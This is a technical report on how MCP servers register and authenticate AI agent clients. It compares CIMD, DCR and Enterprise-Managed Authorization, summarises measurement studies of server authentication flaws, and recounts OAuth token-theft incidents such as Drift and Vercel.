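The Acme assistant listens at `127.0.0.1` (also called `localhost`) on an employee's laptop. Suppose another program on that laptop starts a login with Acme's client ID and a PKCE challenge that the program generated itself. The authorization server fetches Acme's genuine document, and every check succeeds. The employee sees `acme.example` on the consent screen and approves. The server then sends the authorization code to the local port where the other program is listening.

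The same attack works under DCR, but the consent screen may now be more persuasive because it shows the vendor's real domain.

An attacker first needs a program running on the laptop, and that program may well be able to steal tokens or browser sessions directly. A more ordinary risk for a company trying to control its agents is that an employee could give an unapproved agent the client ID of an approved desktop product. The allowlist would admit the agent, and the logs would show the approved product.

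The Model Context Protocol specification acknowledges that CIMD can't prevent localhost impersonation by itself. It recommends an extra warning when a client has only local redirect URIs, and lets servers require attestation, which is outside evidence that the program is genuine. The warning is a weak defence because it also appears for legitimate desktop programs such as Claude Code, whose metadata document lists only local addresses. Because Claude Code uses a different port each session, Anthropic asks servers to ignore the port for both `localhost` and `127.0.0.1`. The OAuth rules already require this for `127.0.0.1`.

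Phones have attestation services that can verify an app's identity, but Parecki and Smith's slides give no standard method for desktop programs. They suggest having the company's device-management system deliver a credential to the program, or persuading desktop operating system makers to add attestation. Parecki also recommends DPoP, which ties a token to a key the client holds. This stops a thief from using a stolen token elsewhere, but it doesn't stop an impostor from completing its own login and getting a token tied to its own key.

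Until attestation is available, a company can control which programs run on its laptops. The OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit Dec 2026 MCP Security Interoperability Event* (2026), a plan for testing products together, points out that this control doesn't cover unmanaged computers. When employees use their own computers, giving desktop clients narrow scopes is probably the most useful limit.

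### Look-alike domains and changed documents

The attacker with `ledgerly-login.example` passes every CIMD check because they control that domain. The server can look for warning signs, such as a recently registered domain, a name close to a popular one, or an unusual number of client IDs on one site. It can also withhold the client's name and logo until someone has reviewed them. These measures catch careless attackers, but a patient one can register a domain months ahead. With an allowlist, the attacker would have to persuade an administrator to add their domain.

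A client can also change after approval. Suppose Ledgerly's document gains a second redirect URI on a new domain. The vendor may have opened another data centre, or someone may have broken into its website, and the document alone doesn't show which. Parecki and Smith leave the response to the server, which may accept the change, ask users for consent again or cancel existing access. A sensible rule would be to accept routine key changes at the same address but ask for fresh approval when a new redirect domain appears. The server detects a change only when it next fetches the document, so a long cache period delays both the discovery of a malicious change and the vendor's repairs.

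Draft 03 also forbids vendors from serving different versions of the document to different requesters. Otherwise a reviewer could see a harmless description while the authorization server received a different one. A reviewer who fetches the document only once won't detect a violation.

The most complete change is a new owner, which can happen if Ledgerly lets its domain lapse. Whoever registers the domain next can take over the client's identity, possibly along with consent that employees gave years earlier. The slides suggest asking for consent again when the domain's registration record changes. Pre-registering the address doesn't help much, because the new owner controls the redirect address too. It would help more if the administrator had also stored Ledgerly's public key, because the new owner wouldn't have the matching private key to sign with.

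### Making the server fetch an internal address

Automatic fetching lets a stranger make the authorization server contact an address of their choice, and that server may be able to reach systems inside the company that outsiders can't. In an attack called server-side request forgery, an attacker can send a client ID on a domain that resolves to an internal machine, then use the error or response time to work out whether anything is there.

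Draft 03 forbids servers from fetching from private and other special-purpose network addresses. The ban also covers URLs inside the document, such as those for keys and the logo. Refusing redirects also stops a public page from forwarding the server to an internal one. The server must check the network address it actually connects to, because an attacker who runs the domain's name server could give a public address for the check and a private one for the connection.

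Janssen blocks private addresses by default. Parecki and Smith also suggest fetching only after the user has signed in, so that anonymous visitors can't trigger requests. Ping Identity creates the client before sign-in, which makes its policy check before the fetch more important. Attackers could also use repeated fetches to flood somebody else's website, so allauth limits how often it fetches.

The ban creates a problem for companies that build their own agents and host the agents' documents on internal websites. The authorization server isn't allowed to fetch those documents, so the company has to publish them on a public site, or pre-register the clients and supply their details some other way.

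### MCP still cites the first draft

MCP's July 2026 text tells developers to follow draft 00 of CIMD, from Parecki and Smith (2025), in *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*. That draft expired in April 2026, and Parecki and Smith had published draft 02 three weeks before the MCP revision came out. Several rules have changed since draft 00:

| Subject | Draft 00, October 2025 | Draft 03, November 2026 |
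|---|---|---|
| Redirects during the fetch | No rule | Forbidden |
| Private network addresses | Servers should avoid them | Servers must not fetch from them |
| Ports in local redirect URIs | Exact match, with no stated exception | May vary |
| Authentication methods | One method per document | A list, with `none` assumed if the document names no method |
| Failed fetches | Stop the login | Separate rules for temporary and final failures |
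| Logos | Servers should download them in advance | Servers must do so if they display them |
| Pre-registered addresses | Not covered | Described as a valid arrangement |

A product can therefore follow the draft that MCP cites and still lack some of the protections described here. A company choosing an authorization server should ask which draft it implements and whether it refuses redirects and private addresses.

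The change in authentication methods also affects logins because some servers still read the older single-value field and treat it as binding. During the transition, OpenAI's document for ChatGPT lists `private_key_jwt` in the single-value field and `none` and `private_key_jwt` in the newer list.

### Which products support it

VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, was the first MCP client to ship CIMD, according to Parecki, before the November 2025 revision adopted it. The *MCP compatibility matrix* (2026) from Zuplo, which sells API gateways, covers 22 clients and developer kits and was last checked in July 2026. Seven supported CIMD, including ChatGPT, the Claude apps, Claude Code and the code editor Zed. VS Code and one developer kit had partial support.

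Of the five products that did not support it, four don't run the OAuth login at all, and the fifth was Google's Gemini CLI. Zuplo found no primary source either way for the other eight, which include the code editor Cursor and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. More products may therefore support it than the table suggests, and some will have changed since July.

Support for CIMD among authorization servers is recent and often provisional. Keycloak (2026), an open-source identity server, added it as an experimental feature in April, and Clerk released a beta in August. FusionAuth added it in October in version 1.70. Authlete, which sells OAuth components to developers, turns it off by default. Auth0, PingFederate, Janssen and allauth also support it, though allauth accepts only public clients. Ping Identity warns that later drafts may break compatibility. Zuplo hasn't yet verified support by identity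 provider, so there is no good estimate of how many companies could use CIMD today.

DCR is still widespread. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found that 1,118 of 2,428 MCP servers with OAuth, or 46%, advertised a registration endpoint. A server that supports both DCR and CIMD may still receive DCR requests from clients that could use CIMD. According to Anthropic, Claude normally chooses CIMD only if the authorization server also lists `none` among its authentication methods. Claude can sign its requests instead, but outside enterprise-managed logins it does so only for some servers. A company that removes `none` to block unauthenticated clients may therefore cause Claude to fall back to DCR, unless it also closes the registration endpoint.

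The OpenID Foundation plans to present results from its interoperability tests between 7 and 9 December 2026. The results should show which products work together, and pre-registration is one of the listed features. But a product can earn its CIMD mark by passing with only one partner, on one metadata feature and one authentication method. The tests don't cover redirects, private addresses or look-alike domains, so buyers will have to check those themselves.

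## How well do deployed servers check their callers?

Registering a client matters only if the server authenticates its callers, and many MCP servers don't. Huijun Zhou, Haoyang Zhang and colleagues (May 2026) counted these servers in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*.

They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index services on the public Internet, for traces of MCP such as its message names and session headers. After removing duplicates, they had 28,715 candidates. A script then sent each candidate MCP's opening handshake, and 7,973 live servers gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found that all but one were MCP servers.

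Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools to anyone who connected. Another 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29.00%) relied on a static token or API key. So about seven in ten had no OAuth client ID to check, and the choice between registration methods concerns only the servers that used OAuth.

### What is behind an open server

Leaving a server open is sometimes reasonable. A server that searches public documentation, for example, may not need a login. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data.

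One was a company's customer database. It was meant for internal use but had no authentication, so anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records with customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The team reported the flaw and obtained a CVE identifier, which is a reference number in the public catalogue of software flaws. The study doesn't give the size of the selection, so we can't estimate how many of the other open servers hold real data. The 40.55% is the share of servers that don't check their callers, and the number of leaks among them could be small.

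The scan also covered only servers that FOFA and Shodan can find. It missed those behind firewalls or on private networks, which are the ones a company is most likely to run for its own staff. These servers may be better protected, or their owners may have skipped authentication because they assumed, as the owner of the customer database seems to have, that no outsider could connect.

Other counts give quite different shares. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) searched eleven sources in July 2026, including software registries and certificate logs as well as the search engines. In the run that confirmed the most servers, 106 of 464 (23%) let a stranger call tools without a credential. *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026) puts the share at 53% of 8,774 remote servers. That figure comes from a directory's own telemetry, reported on a personal blog,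 so it deserves less weight than the other two.

These populations differ too much to show whether servers are getting better or worse at checking callers. Many of the servers are also short-lived. Three days after Padilla's largest run, 193 of the 464 servers no longer responded. Padilla infers that developers put servers online without a security review, but abandoned experiments would produce the same pattern.

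Padilla found that 91.8% of the audited servers lacked OAuth, but that figure includes servers that use API keys or static tokens. Padilla also excluded any server that answered the handshake with an authentication error, so the audit omits many of the servers that do reject unauthenticated callers.

### Testing the servers that use OAuth

Zhou and colleagues went on to test whether the servers with OAuth carried out its checks properly. Each test needed a registered client, and registering by hand at every server would have taken too long. They therefore kept only the 1,118 servers that advertised an endpoint for Dynamic Client Registration (DCR). From these they removed:

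- 387 duplicates, such as several copies of one deployment
- 316 servers behind strict enterprise access controls
- 207 that failed to connect or to run
- 50 whose registration endpoint did not exist, although they advertised one
- 32 that turned out to require no authentication
- 7 that completed the authorization without any action by a user

This left 119 servers, about 1.5% of the live ones. The sample probably over-represents lax servers, because the 316 with strict access controls were excluded. The 1,310 OAuth servers that did not advertise DCR were never considered for it.

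The researchers connected to each server with VS Code's Copilot assistant and recorded the traffic. Their tool reassembled the messages into complete logins, since some flaws show only when the request, the response and the token exchange are viewed together. It first checked the recorded traffic for missing protections, then changed individual values in a request to see whether the server would reject them. The researchers used their own accounts and stopped before reaching anyone else's data.

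The tool raised 379 alerts. The researchers confirmed 325 by hand, rejected 54 and found one flaw that the tool had missed. All 119 servers had at least one flaw.

| What the server failed to do | Servers (of 119) | What the check protects |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the redirect URIs that a stranger can register | 114 | Keeps codes from going to addresses nobody has vetted |
| Insist on PKCE in its hashed form | 81 | Makes a stolen code useless |
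| Show the redirect URI on the consent page | 72 | Lets users see where their approval leads |
| Match the redirect URI in a request to the registered one | 28 | Keeps codes away from other addresses |
| Check that the client ID is registered | 12 | Stops an unknown program from using a familiar name |
| Use PKCE in its own login to the service behind it | 12 | Extends the protection to the second login |
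| Protect the return address carried in that second login | 7 | Stops outsiders from changing where the result goes |
| Make each authorization code work only once | 6 | Limits the use of a stolen code |
| Tie each login to a fresh random value | 3 | Lets a client reject a login it did not start |

The nine counts add up to 335, ten more than the total the study reports. The study also gives the PKCE share as 68.1% in its results but 67.5% in its discussion. These differences are too small to matter here.

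### Which of these flaws are mistakes

The largest number in the table partly reflects a design choice. MCP's rules recommended DCR until November 2025, and a server that wants to admit any web-based client has to accept redirect URIs on domains it doesn't know. Zhou and colleagues count this as a flaw because a stranger can then register their own address and receive the authorization code of any user who approves the client. That risk is real, but the 114 servers were mostly doing what open registration requires. The researchers also selected the servers for offering DCR, so the result doesn't show how common the flaw is among MCP servers in general.

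Open registration is more dangerous when users can't see where their approval will be sent. An attentive employee might notice an odd redirect URI on the consent page, but 72 of the 119 servers did not show it there. The study doesn't report how many of these also accepted any redirect URI, but 114 servers did, so the overlap must be at least 114 + 72 − 119 = 67. On more than half of the tested servers, then, a stranger could register any address and the consent page would not show it. This is more worrying than the 114 alone, and showing the address is a fairly easy fix.

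It's harder to find a design reason for the 81 servers that let a client weaken PKCE. They accepted either a login with no challenge or one using the `plain` method, where the challenge is the unhashed verifier, so anyone who sees the request can redeem the code. MCP requires clients to use PKCE, but according to Zhou and colleagues it only recommends that servers enforce it, and they want enforcement made mandatory. A client that always sends a hashed challenge probably keeps most of its protection even on these servers, but an attacker may get the user to open a login request with the challenge removed.

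Security problems like those in MCP servers were clearly widespread in ordinary OAuth deployments before agents arrived. The study cites OAuch, a 2022 test of 100 OAuth login providers, in which 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. PKCE could be weakened at 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% of the MCP servers, though the samples aren't comparable enough for an exact ranking.

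Twelve servers accepted client IDs that nobody had registered, which is not justified even under CIMD. CIMD requires a server to fetch an unknown client's description from its web address before admitting it, but the researchers sent a made-up name with no address. On a server that accepts such a name, a list of registered clients is little help in identifying who is connecting, and the consent page may show the name of a program the company trusts.

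This check also produced 18 false alarms among its 30 alerts, because the tool stopped following a login after five redirects and some servers rejected the unknown client later than that. A company that scans its own servers with a similar tool should confirm the alerts by hand before blaming anyone.

Of the 28 servers that did not require clients to use their registered redirect URI, 15 accepted an entirely different domain. The other 13 accepted smaller changes, such as a nonexistent path.

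Some flaws arise only when the MCP server adds a second login, in which it signs the user in to another service, such as the note-taking product Notion, and acts as an OAuth client itself. Of the 119 servers, 81 do this (by coincidence the same number as for PKCE). Twelve servers required PKCE from the agent but did not use it in their own login to the other service. About half of the 81 put the address for the final result inside the second login, and seven of these did not check whether someone had altered it on the way. Zhou and colleagues recommend that the server keep the address in its own records and send only a random reference to it.

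The study attributes much of the problem to how quickly MCP's rules changed, and suggests that many developers implemented just enough to make connections work. This is plausible, but the study doesn't compare old servers with new ones, so it can't show that the older ones are worse.

### When one caller gets another's access

A server can also fail to distinguish its callers after login. For example, a company may run an MCP server that lets assistants read and post messages in Slack. An employee connects an assistant and approves the access, and the server stores the resulting Slack token. If the server doesn't tie that approval to the assistant, the next program to connect can use the same Slack account without anyone's approval.

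*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, March 2026) describes a flaw called caller identity confusion. It is a form of the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority for a caller who lacks it. An unregistered agent that can reach a server with this flaw needs neither a stolen password nor a client ID. If the server uses an employee's Slack token, Slack receives a valid token and can't distinguish the agent's requests from the employee's.

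Huang and colleagues found three designs in use. Some servers never check authorization. Others check once and reuse the result for every later call. A smaller number tie authorization to the caller and request it again when a new caller appears. Only this design distinguishes one caller from another.

To find out how common each design is, they analysed the source code of 6,137 open-source MCP servers, 2,421 written in Python and 3,716 in JavaScript or TypeScript. Their tool, MCPAuthChecker, works in three stages:

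1. It finds the code that runs when an agent calls a tool. Developers connect tools to code in many different ways, so the tool recognises seven patterns.
2. It follows the code from there to any sensitive operation, such as running a command, reading a file or contacting another service. Along the way it looks for an authorization check that applies to the current call.
3. If there is a check but its effect is unclear, the tool runs the server on the researchers' own machine and makes a test call. If the call succeeds without new authorization, the server was relying on an earlier approval.

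The tool classed 2,846 of the projects, or 46.4%, as insecure. In the study's breakdown, 1,279 have no check, 242 check once and store the result, and 1,639 check while running but rely on what is in memory or check only some calls. Some projects are in more than one group. Projects in the first group have no authorization that could be applied to the wrong caller, so the 46.4% includes missing authentication as well as caller identity confusion.

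The same breakdown lists 2,554 secure projects and 2,846 insecure ones, which leaves 737 in neither group. Excluding those 737 would raise the insecure share to about 53% of the remaining 5,400. However, the tool's errors could inflate the insecure share. In a sample of 100 projects, it missed 8% to 10% of the authorization it should have detected, and a missed check can make a secure project look insecure.

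Popular projects were no more secure than others. Among projects with up to 50 GitHub stars, 48% were secure, compared with 35% of those with more than 1,000. The difference may not mean much, because the more popular group had only 23 secure projects. Huang and colleagues separately examined 87 popular MCP-related projects and found that eight had authentication problems that could have let an outsider run commands on the server.

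My main reservation about the 46.4% would apply to any study of code: nobody may be running it.

Most of the 6,137 servers (5,246) had 50 stars or fewer, and some have probably never had a user besides their author. Many MCP servers also run locally, and only the application that started them can call them, so there is no second caller to confuse with the first. The researchers ran both local and network servers behind a proxy, so their count doesn't separate the two.

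Neither study shows how many live servers mix up their callers. Zhou and colleagues tested only the login on live servers, and Huang and colleagues examined what happens after the login, but only in code.

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose that a server open a separate session for each connection, store the caller's token and client ID in it, and refuse any call from outside a session. Their sample code compares the stored client ID with a name the connecting program supplies, and an impostor could supply the same name. A server that follows MCP's authorization rules can identify callers more reliably, because every request carries an access token it can verify. The developer still has to make sure the server uses that caller's Slack token.

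Dhamsania advises developers to fetch such credentials on each call instead of storing them when the server starts, since a company can't easily revoke a token that a running program holds in memory. This makes it easier to cut off access, but it doesn't separate callers that all share one credential.

### Attacks on MCP servers

Attackers have already found some of these gaps. In April 2026 they were exploiting a flaw in nginx-ui, an open-source web interface for managing the widely used nginx web server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Nginx-ui MCP Flaw Actively Exploited in the Wild* traces the flaw to one missing function call, which left the recently added MCP endpoint open to requests without a login. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Nginx UI* (2026) warned that anyone on the network could call every MCP tool and take over the web server completely.

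The product also had a list of network addresses allowed to use MCP, but according to Rapid7, a security company, the list allowed every address by default. Administrators who had protected the ordinary interface with a password had no obvious reason to suspect that the product now had a second, unprotected interface. An update to existing software can therefore create an open MCP server that nobody in the company decided to run.

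A different kind of failure affected LiteLLM, a gateway that companies place between their applications and AI models. Its MCP endpoint had an OAuth fallback that could replace the caller's identity with an empty record, so the gateway let through calls it should have refused. Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog Was an Authentication Check* (2026) reports that on 2 September 2026 this became the first MCP flaw in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. A scan that checks only whether a server supports OAuth would have missed it.

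Mittwald, a German web host, offered an MCP server so that customers' AI assistants could manage their hosting accounts. According to David (2026) in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, which cites the company's incident report, an attacker used a flaw in the server to read the session tokens of customers who had used it, and compromised 56 customer projects. The customers had logged in properly, but a session token represents a login that has already taken place, so whoever holds it doesn't need the password. An MCP server that acts for many customers collects many such tokens, and a single flaw can expose them all.

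### Registered clients as the way in

The largest of these incidents involved Drift, a registered and approved client. Drift is an AI chat agent for company websites, owned by the sales-software company Salesloft. Companies using Drift connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer data, and Drift held the resulting OAuth tokens.

An attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, according to The Record, which cites an investigation by the security company Mandiant. The attacker later got into Drift's cloud environment and stole the tokens for customers' integrations. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker used the tokens between about 8 and 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The attacker then searched the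 data for passwords and for keys to other systems. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025).

None of the nine checks in the Fudan tests would have prevented this. Drift's registration was genuine, its customers had consented, and Salesforce had issued the tokens to the intended service. But the tokens worked for anyone who held them. DPoP would have helped only if Drift had kept its keys where the attacker could not reach them.

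The attacker's use of the tokens looked unusual. Of the 20 network addresses that Larsen and colleagues published, 18 were exits of the anonymity network Tor. A rule that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own addresses would probably have blocked most of this traffic. The attacker deleted the query jobs afterwards, but the logs survived, so customers could still check what had been taken.

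Registration helped with the response because all the tokens belonged to one known client, so Salesloft and Salesforce could revoke them all on 20 August. But the damage was wider than first reported. On 28 August Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised, including those for services other than Salesforce.

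The Vercel breach of April 2026 began with a grant to Context.ai that Vercel may not have known about. In June 2025, Context.ai had launched a consumer workspace where AI agents could make documents and act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and chose "Allow All" when asked for permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Vercel itself was not a customer, so a review of its suppliers would not have turned up Context.ai.

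Context.ai discovered an intruder in its cloud environment in March, stopped the attack and closed the consumer product. It learned only in April, partly from information Vercel supplied, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. Closing a product does not by itself cancel the access its users have granted, and a company can't cancel a grant it doesn't know about.

Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker used the employee's Google account to get into the employee's Vercel account and then into Vercel's internal systems. The attacker read customers' environment variables, settings where developers often keep passwords and API keys. Vercel had encrypted these, but the attacker could decrypt those that customers had not marked as sensitive. Vercel told affected customers to replace the credentials and warned that deleting a project was not enough, because a stolen key may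 still work on another system. It closed the incident on 16 October, six months after its first notice.

Vercel also published the client ID of Context.ai's Google application because the theft may have affected hundreds of users at many organisations. Google Workspace administrators elsewhere could use the ID to check whether any employee had connected the same tool. According to Context.ai, Vercel's own settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access.

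## Can the company, rather than each employee, decide which clients connect?

At Vercel, an employee could give an outside agent broad access to a work account without asking the company. Enterprise-Managed Authorization (EMA), an extension to MCP, moves this decision to the company's identity provider (IdP), the system that signs staff in and stores their groups and roles. An administrator decides which clients may connect to which MCP servers, and for which employees. The connections then work for those employees from their first login.

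### What 4,000 approvals look like to an employer

Suppose a company has 500 employees and wants all of them to use one AI assistant with eight MCP servers, each run by a different vendor. If every employee approves every connection, that makes 500 × 8 = 4,000 approvals. Each new hire adds eight more, and a ninth server would add 500.

The vendors keep the records of these approvals. When an employee connects the assistant to the project tracker, the IdP may log that the employee signed in to the tracker, but the tracker issues its token directly to the assistant. Parecki wrote in May 2025 that such connections were happening "behind the back of the IdP".

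An administrator therefore can't tell from the identity provider who has connected the assistant to which services, or with which permissions. The Model Context Protocol maintainers add that an employee can connect a personal account to a work tool, because the ordinary flow doesn't require a company identity. When someone leaves, the company has to revoke access at each service separately.

Some vendors let their customers control which clients connect. Qlik, for example, requires an administrator to approve a client before anyone else can use it. But a company with eight such vendors has eight consoles to check, and the rules in each may differ.

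Strict rules at one service can also push people towards worse ways of getting access. At Supabase, which hosts databases, only an organisation's owners could connect Claude. In Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, Supabase's security chief, Bil Harmer, says the alternative was giving everyone on the team personal access tokens.

### One connection under EMA

EMA relies on a signed statement called an ID-JAG. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) define it in an IETF draft, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*. They call the general pattern Cross App Access, and it also works for applications that don't use MCP. Parecki works for Okta and Campbell for Ping Identity, both of which sell identity providers.

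For example, the company might want Ledgerly, the web-based agent that analyses invoices, to read bills held by an outside accounting service. The service has its own MCP server and authorization server.

1. The employee signs in to Ledgerly through the company's IdP. The IdP gives Ledgerly an ID token, which is a signed statement that this employee has signed in to Ledgerly.

2. Ledgerly calls the accounting service's MCP server without an access token, gets the usual 401 response and finds the address of the authorization server. That server's metadata shows whether it accepts ID-JAGs.

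3. Ledgerly doesn't open the employee's browser for approval. It authenticates to the IdP, sends the ID token and asks for an ID-JAG in return. In this request, `audience` names the accounting service's authorization server, `resource` names its MCP server, and `scope` lists the permissions Ledgerly wants. WorkOS, which sells login software, calls confusing `audience` with `resource` the most common early mistake.

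4. The IdP checks that it issued the ID token to Ledgerly, then applies the administrator's policy. The policy can depend on the employee's groups and role, and on conditions such as how the employee signed in. If Ledgerly asks to read and change invoices but the policy allows finance staff only to read them, the IdP drops the write permission. If the employee works in marketing and the policy doesn't cover marketing, Ledgerly gets an error and no ID-JAG.

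5. Ledgerly presents the ID-JAG to the accounting service's authorization server and authenticates there too. The server checks the statement and issues an access token. It can grant less than the ID-JAG allows, because the vendor still controls its own tokens.

6. Ledgerly repeats its call with the access token. When the token expires, Ledgerly can get a new ID-JAG from the IdP without interrupting the employee. The draft advises the vendor not to issue a refresh token, since the ID-JAG takes its place.

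The contents of the ID-JAG might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://idp.company.example",
  "sub": "U019488227",
  "email": "employee@company.example",
  "aud": "https://auth.accounting.example",
  "client_id": "https://ledgerly.example/oauth/client.json",
  "resource": "https://mcp.accounting.example",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "jti": "9e43f81b64a33f20116179",
  "iat": 1785196800,
  "exp": 1785197100
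}
```

The IdP (`iss`) states that Ledgerly (`client_id`) may act for one employee (`sub`) at one authorization server (`aud`). The `jti` is a unique identifier for this statement, and the last two fields make it valid for 300 seconds. The draft makes `email`, `resource` and `scope` optional, so a vendor can't rely on receiving them.

### What the vendor has to check

The accounting service has many customers, each with its own identity provider. A perfectly valid signature from one customer's IdP must not open another customer's books. Anthropic tells vendors to work out which customer's workspace the statement is for, then run nine checks in this order:

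| Check | What must be true | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | `iss` exactly matches the issuer that this customer registered | Someone else's IdP vouching for users |
| Keys | The keys come from the address the issuer publishes | An attacker supplying a key along with a forgery |
| Signature | It verifies with one of two approved algorithms | Altered contents |
| Type | The header marks the statement as an ID-JAG | Use of an ID token or other signed statement |
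| Audience | `aud` is this authorization server | Reuse of a statement meant for another service |
| Client | `client_id` matches the client making the request | One client redeeming another's statement |
| Subject | `sub` is present | A statement that identifies no user |
| Time | The statement is current, allowing for 60 seconds of clock difference | Use of an old statement |
| Replay | The server has not seen this `jti` before | A second use of a copied statement |

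The last check is stricter than the draft, which lets a client present the same ID-JAG again when its access token expires. This rarely matters if the ID-JAG lasts only five minutes, but a vendor that issues very short-lived access tokens should expect some clients to try reusing it. Refusing the reused ID-JAG is safer and sends the client back to the IdP, which can apply its policy again.

The vendor then has to match the employee to an account. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (EMA), it should use `sub`, and use the email address only for accounts that existed before the company adopted EMA. Email is risky because whoever runs an identity provider can put any address in that field. Anthropic therefore wants vendors to accept an address only if they have verified it themselves or the customer has proved that it controls the address's domain.

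### Where the client must already be known

The IdP must recognize Ledgerly as an application that employees sign in to, and the accounting service's authorization server must recognize it as an OAuth client. The IdP also needs the client ID that Ledgerly uses at the accounting service, because it writes that ID into the statement.

This rules out Dynamic Client Registration (DCR) at the vendor's authorization server. An administrator sets the client ID in the IdP beforehand, but DCR would generate a new one that isn't in the IdP. A Client ID Metadata Document (CIMD) works well because Ledgerly uses the same web address as its client ID with every vendor, so the IdP doesn't need a separate ID for each one.

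A stable ID is convenient, but Claude's can change. Claude has two CIMD addresses, one for token requests signed with a key and one for unsigned requests. If a vendor starts or stops advertising support for signed requests, Claude may switch addresses. The client check can then fail for every customer whose IdP still has the old address, until an administrator updates it.

The IdP issues an ID-JAG only if it recognises the client and the administrator has allowed that client to use the accounting service. The accounting service must also recognise the client, or it refuses the request. CIMD lets a server recognise a client that hasn't registered with it, but the administrator still has to grant the client permission.

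A refused client can still try the ordinary consent screen. Parecki and colleagues expect an agent to fall back on it when EMA isn't available. If the accounting service still accepts individual approval, an employee can connect a client that has no record in the IdP. A company that wants the IdP's decision to be final therefore needs the vendor to switch off individual approval for its workspace.

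Parecki and colleagues describe a case in which an unregistered email program uses the employee's sign-in to reach a calendar service. The calendar's authorization server has to be configured to allow this. An employer that wants to know which clients connect has no reason to ask for that setting.

Desktop programs are a harder case because the draft recommends EMA only for confidential clients, which can authenticate themselves, and sends public clients to the consent screen. Microsoft's VS Code gets around this by having administrators supply a client ID and secret. Descope, another login company, shows both values being set in a settings file on the employee's computer or through company policy.

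If another program on the laptop can read that secret, it may be able to pose as VS Code to the IdP. An employee who is already signed in might then see nothing unusual while the program collects access to every server approved for VS Code, whereas the ordinary flow would at least have shown a consent screen.

### The Solo.io objection

Before EMA became stable, Christian Posta and Louis Ryan of Solo.io, the company that created the open-source gateway agentgateway, objected to individual approval and self-registration in *MCP Authorization is a Non-Starter for Enterprise*. They argued that MCP's June 2025 rules suited public services, where anyone may connect with any client. Companies want to know exactly what is connecting, so they don't let anonymous clients register themselves.

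Posta and Ryan also argue that asking the employee for consent makes no sense inside a company, because the company has already signed the employee in and its policy should determine what the employee can reach. Their claim that companies don't use authorization-code flows internally is too strong, since staff sign-in through OpenID Connect, a common login standard built on OAuth, often uses one, and EMA itself can start with one. But they are right that the employee's consent adds little when the data belongs to the employer.

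EMA answers these two complaints fairly well by requiring a known client and replacing the employee's approval with the company's policy. Posta and Ryan had already called Parecki's early version of the idea sensible. Posta, Pathan and Kobler, of Solo.io and Okta, later wrote in *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth* that even for an approved connection, asking each user to consent "is the wrong model". The article announced that Solo.io's gateway had adopted EMA.

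Posta and Ryan had asked for more than this, though. They think an MCP server should be able to identify the user, the calling application or agent, and what caused the call. An ID-JAG identifies the user and the application but not the cause, and it doesn't normally distinguish between agents within one application. Posta and Ryan's example is a rule that a tax agent may call the tax calculator and a reservations agent may not, whoever the user is. If both agents run in the same product, they share a client ID, so EMA can't apply that rule.

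The draft reserves an optional field, `act`, for whoever is acting on the user's behalf, but leaves how an IdP should verify the value to later work. It also warns that the client's identity is no substitute for the actor's. Agents that work without a user have no ID token to exchange, so they need their own credentials.

Posta and Ryan also wanted a central policy system to check requests as they arrive, because permissions written into a token go out of date. Under EMA, the IdP applies its policy when it issues an ID-JAG and does not receive the calls that follow. Posta and Ryan would use a gateway, a product Solo.io makes, to check those calls.

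EMA also doesn't cover every internal system. The draft is meant for access across organisational boundaries, and it forbids an IdP to accept its own ID-JAG and issue an access token within the same domain. If the company's IdP also issues the tokens for an internal invoice server, for example, EMA isn't the right tool for that server, but the company can pre-register the clients and set its policy directly in the IdP.

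### Adoption since June 2026

The Model Context Protocol project declared EMA stable on 18 June 2026. Parecki's original post used the example of Claude connecting to a Slack MCP server, which didn't exist yet. Slack now supports this connection.

| Product | Role | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Okta | Identity provider | The first supported, and the only one at Claude's launch |
| Claude, including Claude Code and Cowork | Client | Beta on 18 June, generally available on 24 August |
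| VS Code | Client | Preview from 3 June |
| Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear, Supabase | MCP servers | Named as supporting it at launch |
| Datadog, Notion, Slack | MCP servers | Added for Claude by 24 August |
| Keycloak | Identity software | Experimental |

The August dates and the VS Code release come from WorkOS's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA and your MCP server needs a new grant* (2026). WorkOS also listed Exa, Miro and Zoom as coming soon, and Exa has since published instructions for connecting through Okta.

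Some vendors on the launch list didn't offer the feature to every customer. Atlassian first offered its support as a private beta. Slack requires its Enterprise+ plan, and Exa requires an organisation with single sign-on and a synchronised staff directory.

A company could use Keycloak, the open-source identity server, to try EMA without a commercial provider. But Keycloak's *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* guide tells administrators not to use the feature in production, because later versions may make incompatible changes to it. Although EMA is described as "stable", the ID-JAG format it relies on is still an IETF draft, and version 04 had an expiry date of 22 November 2026.

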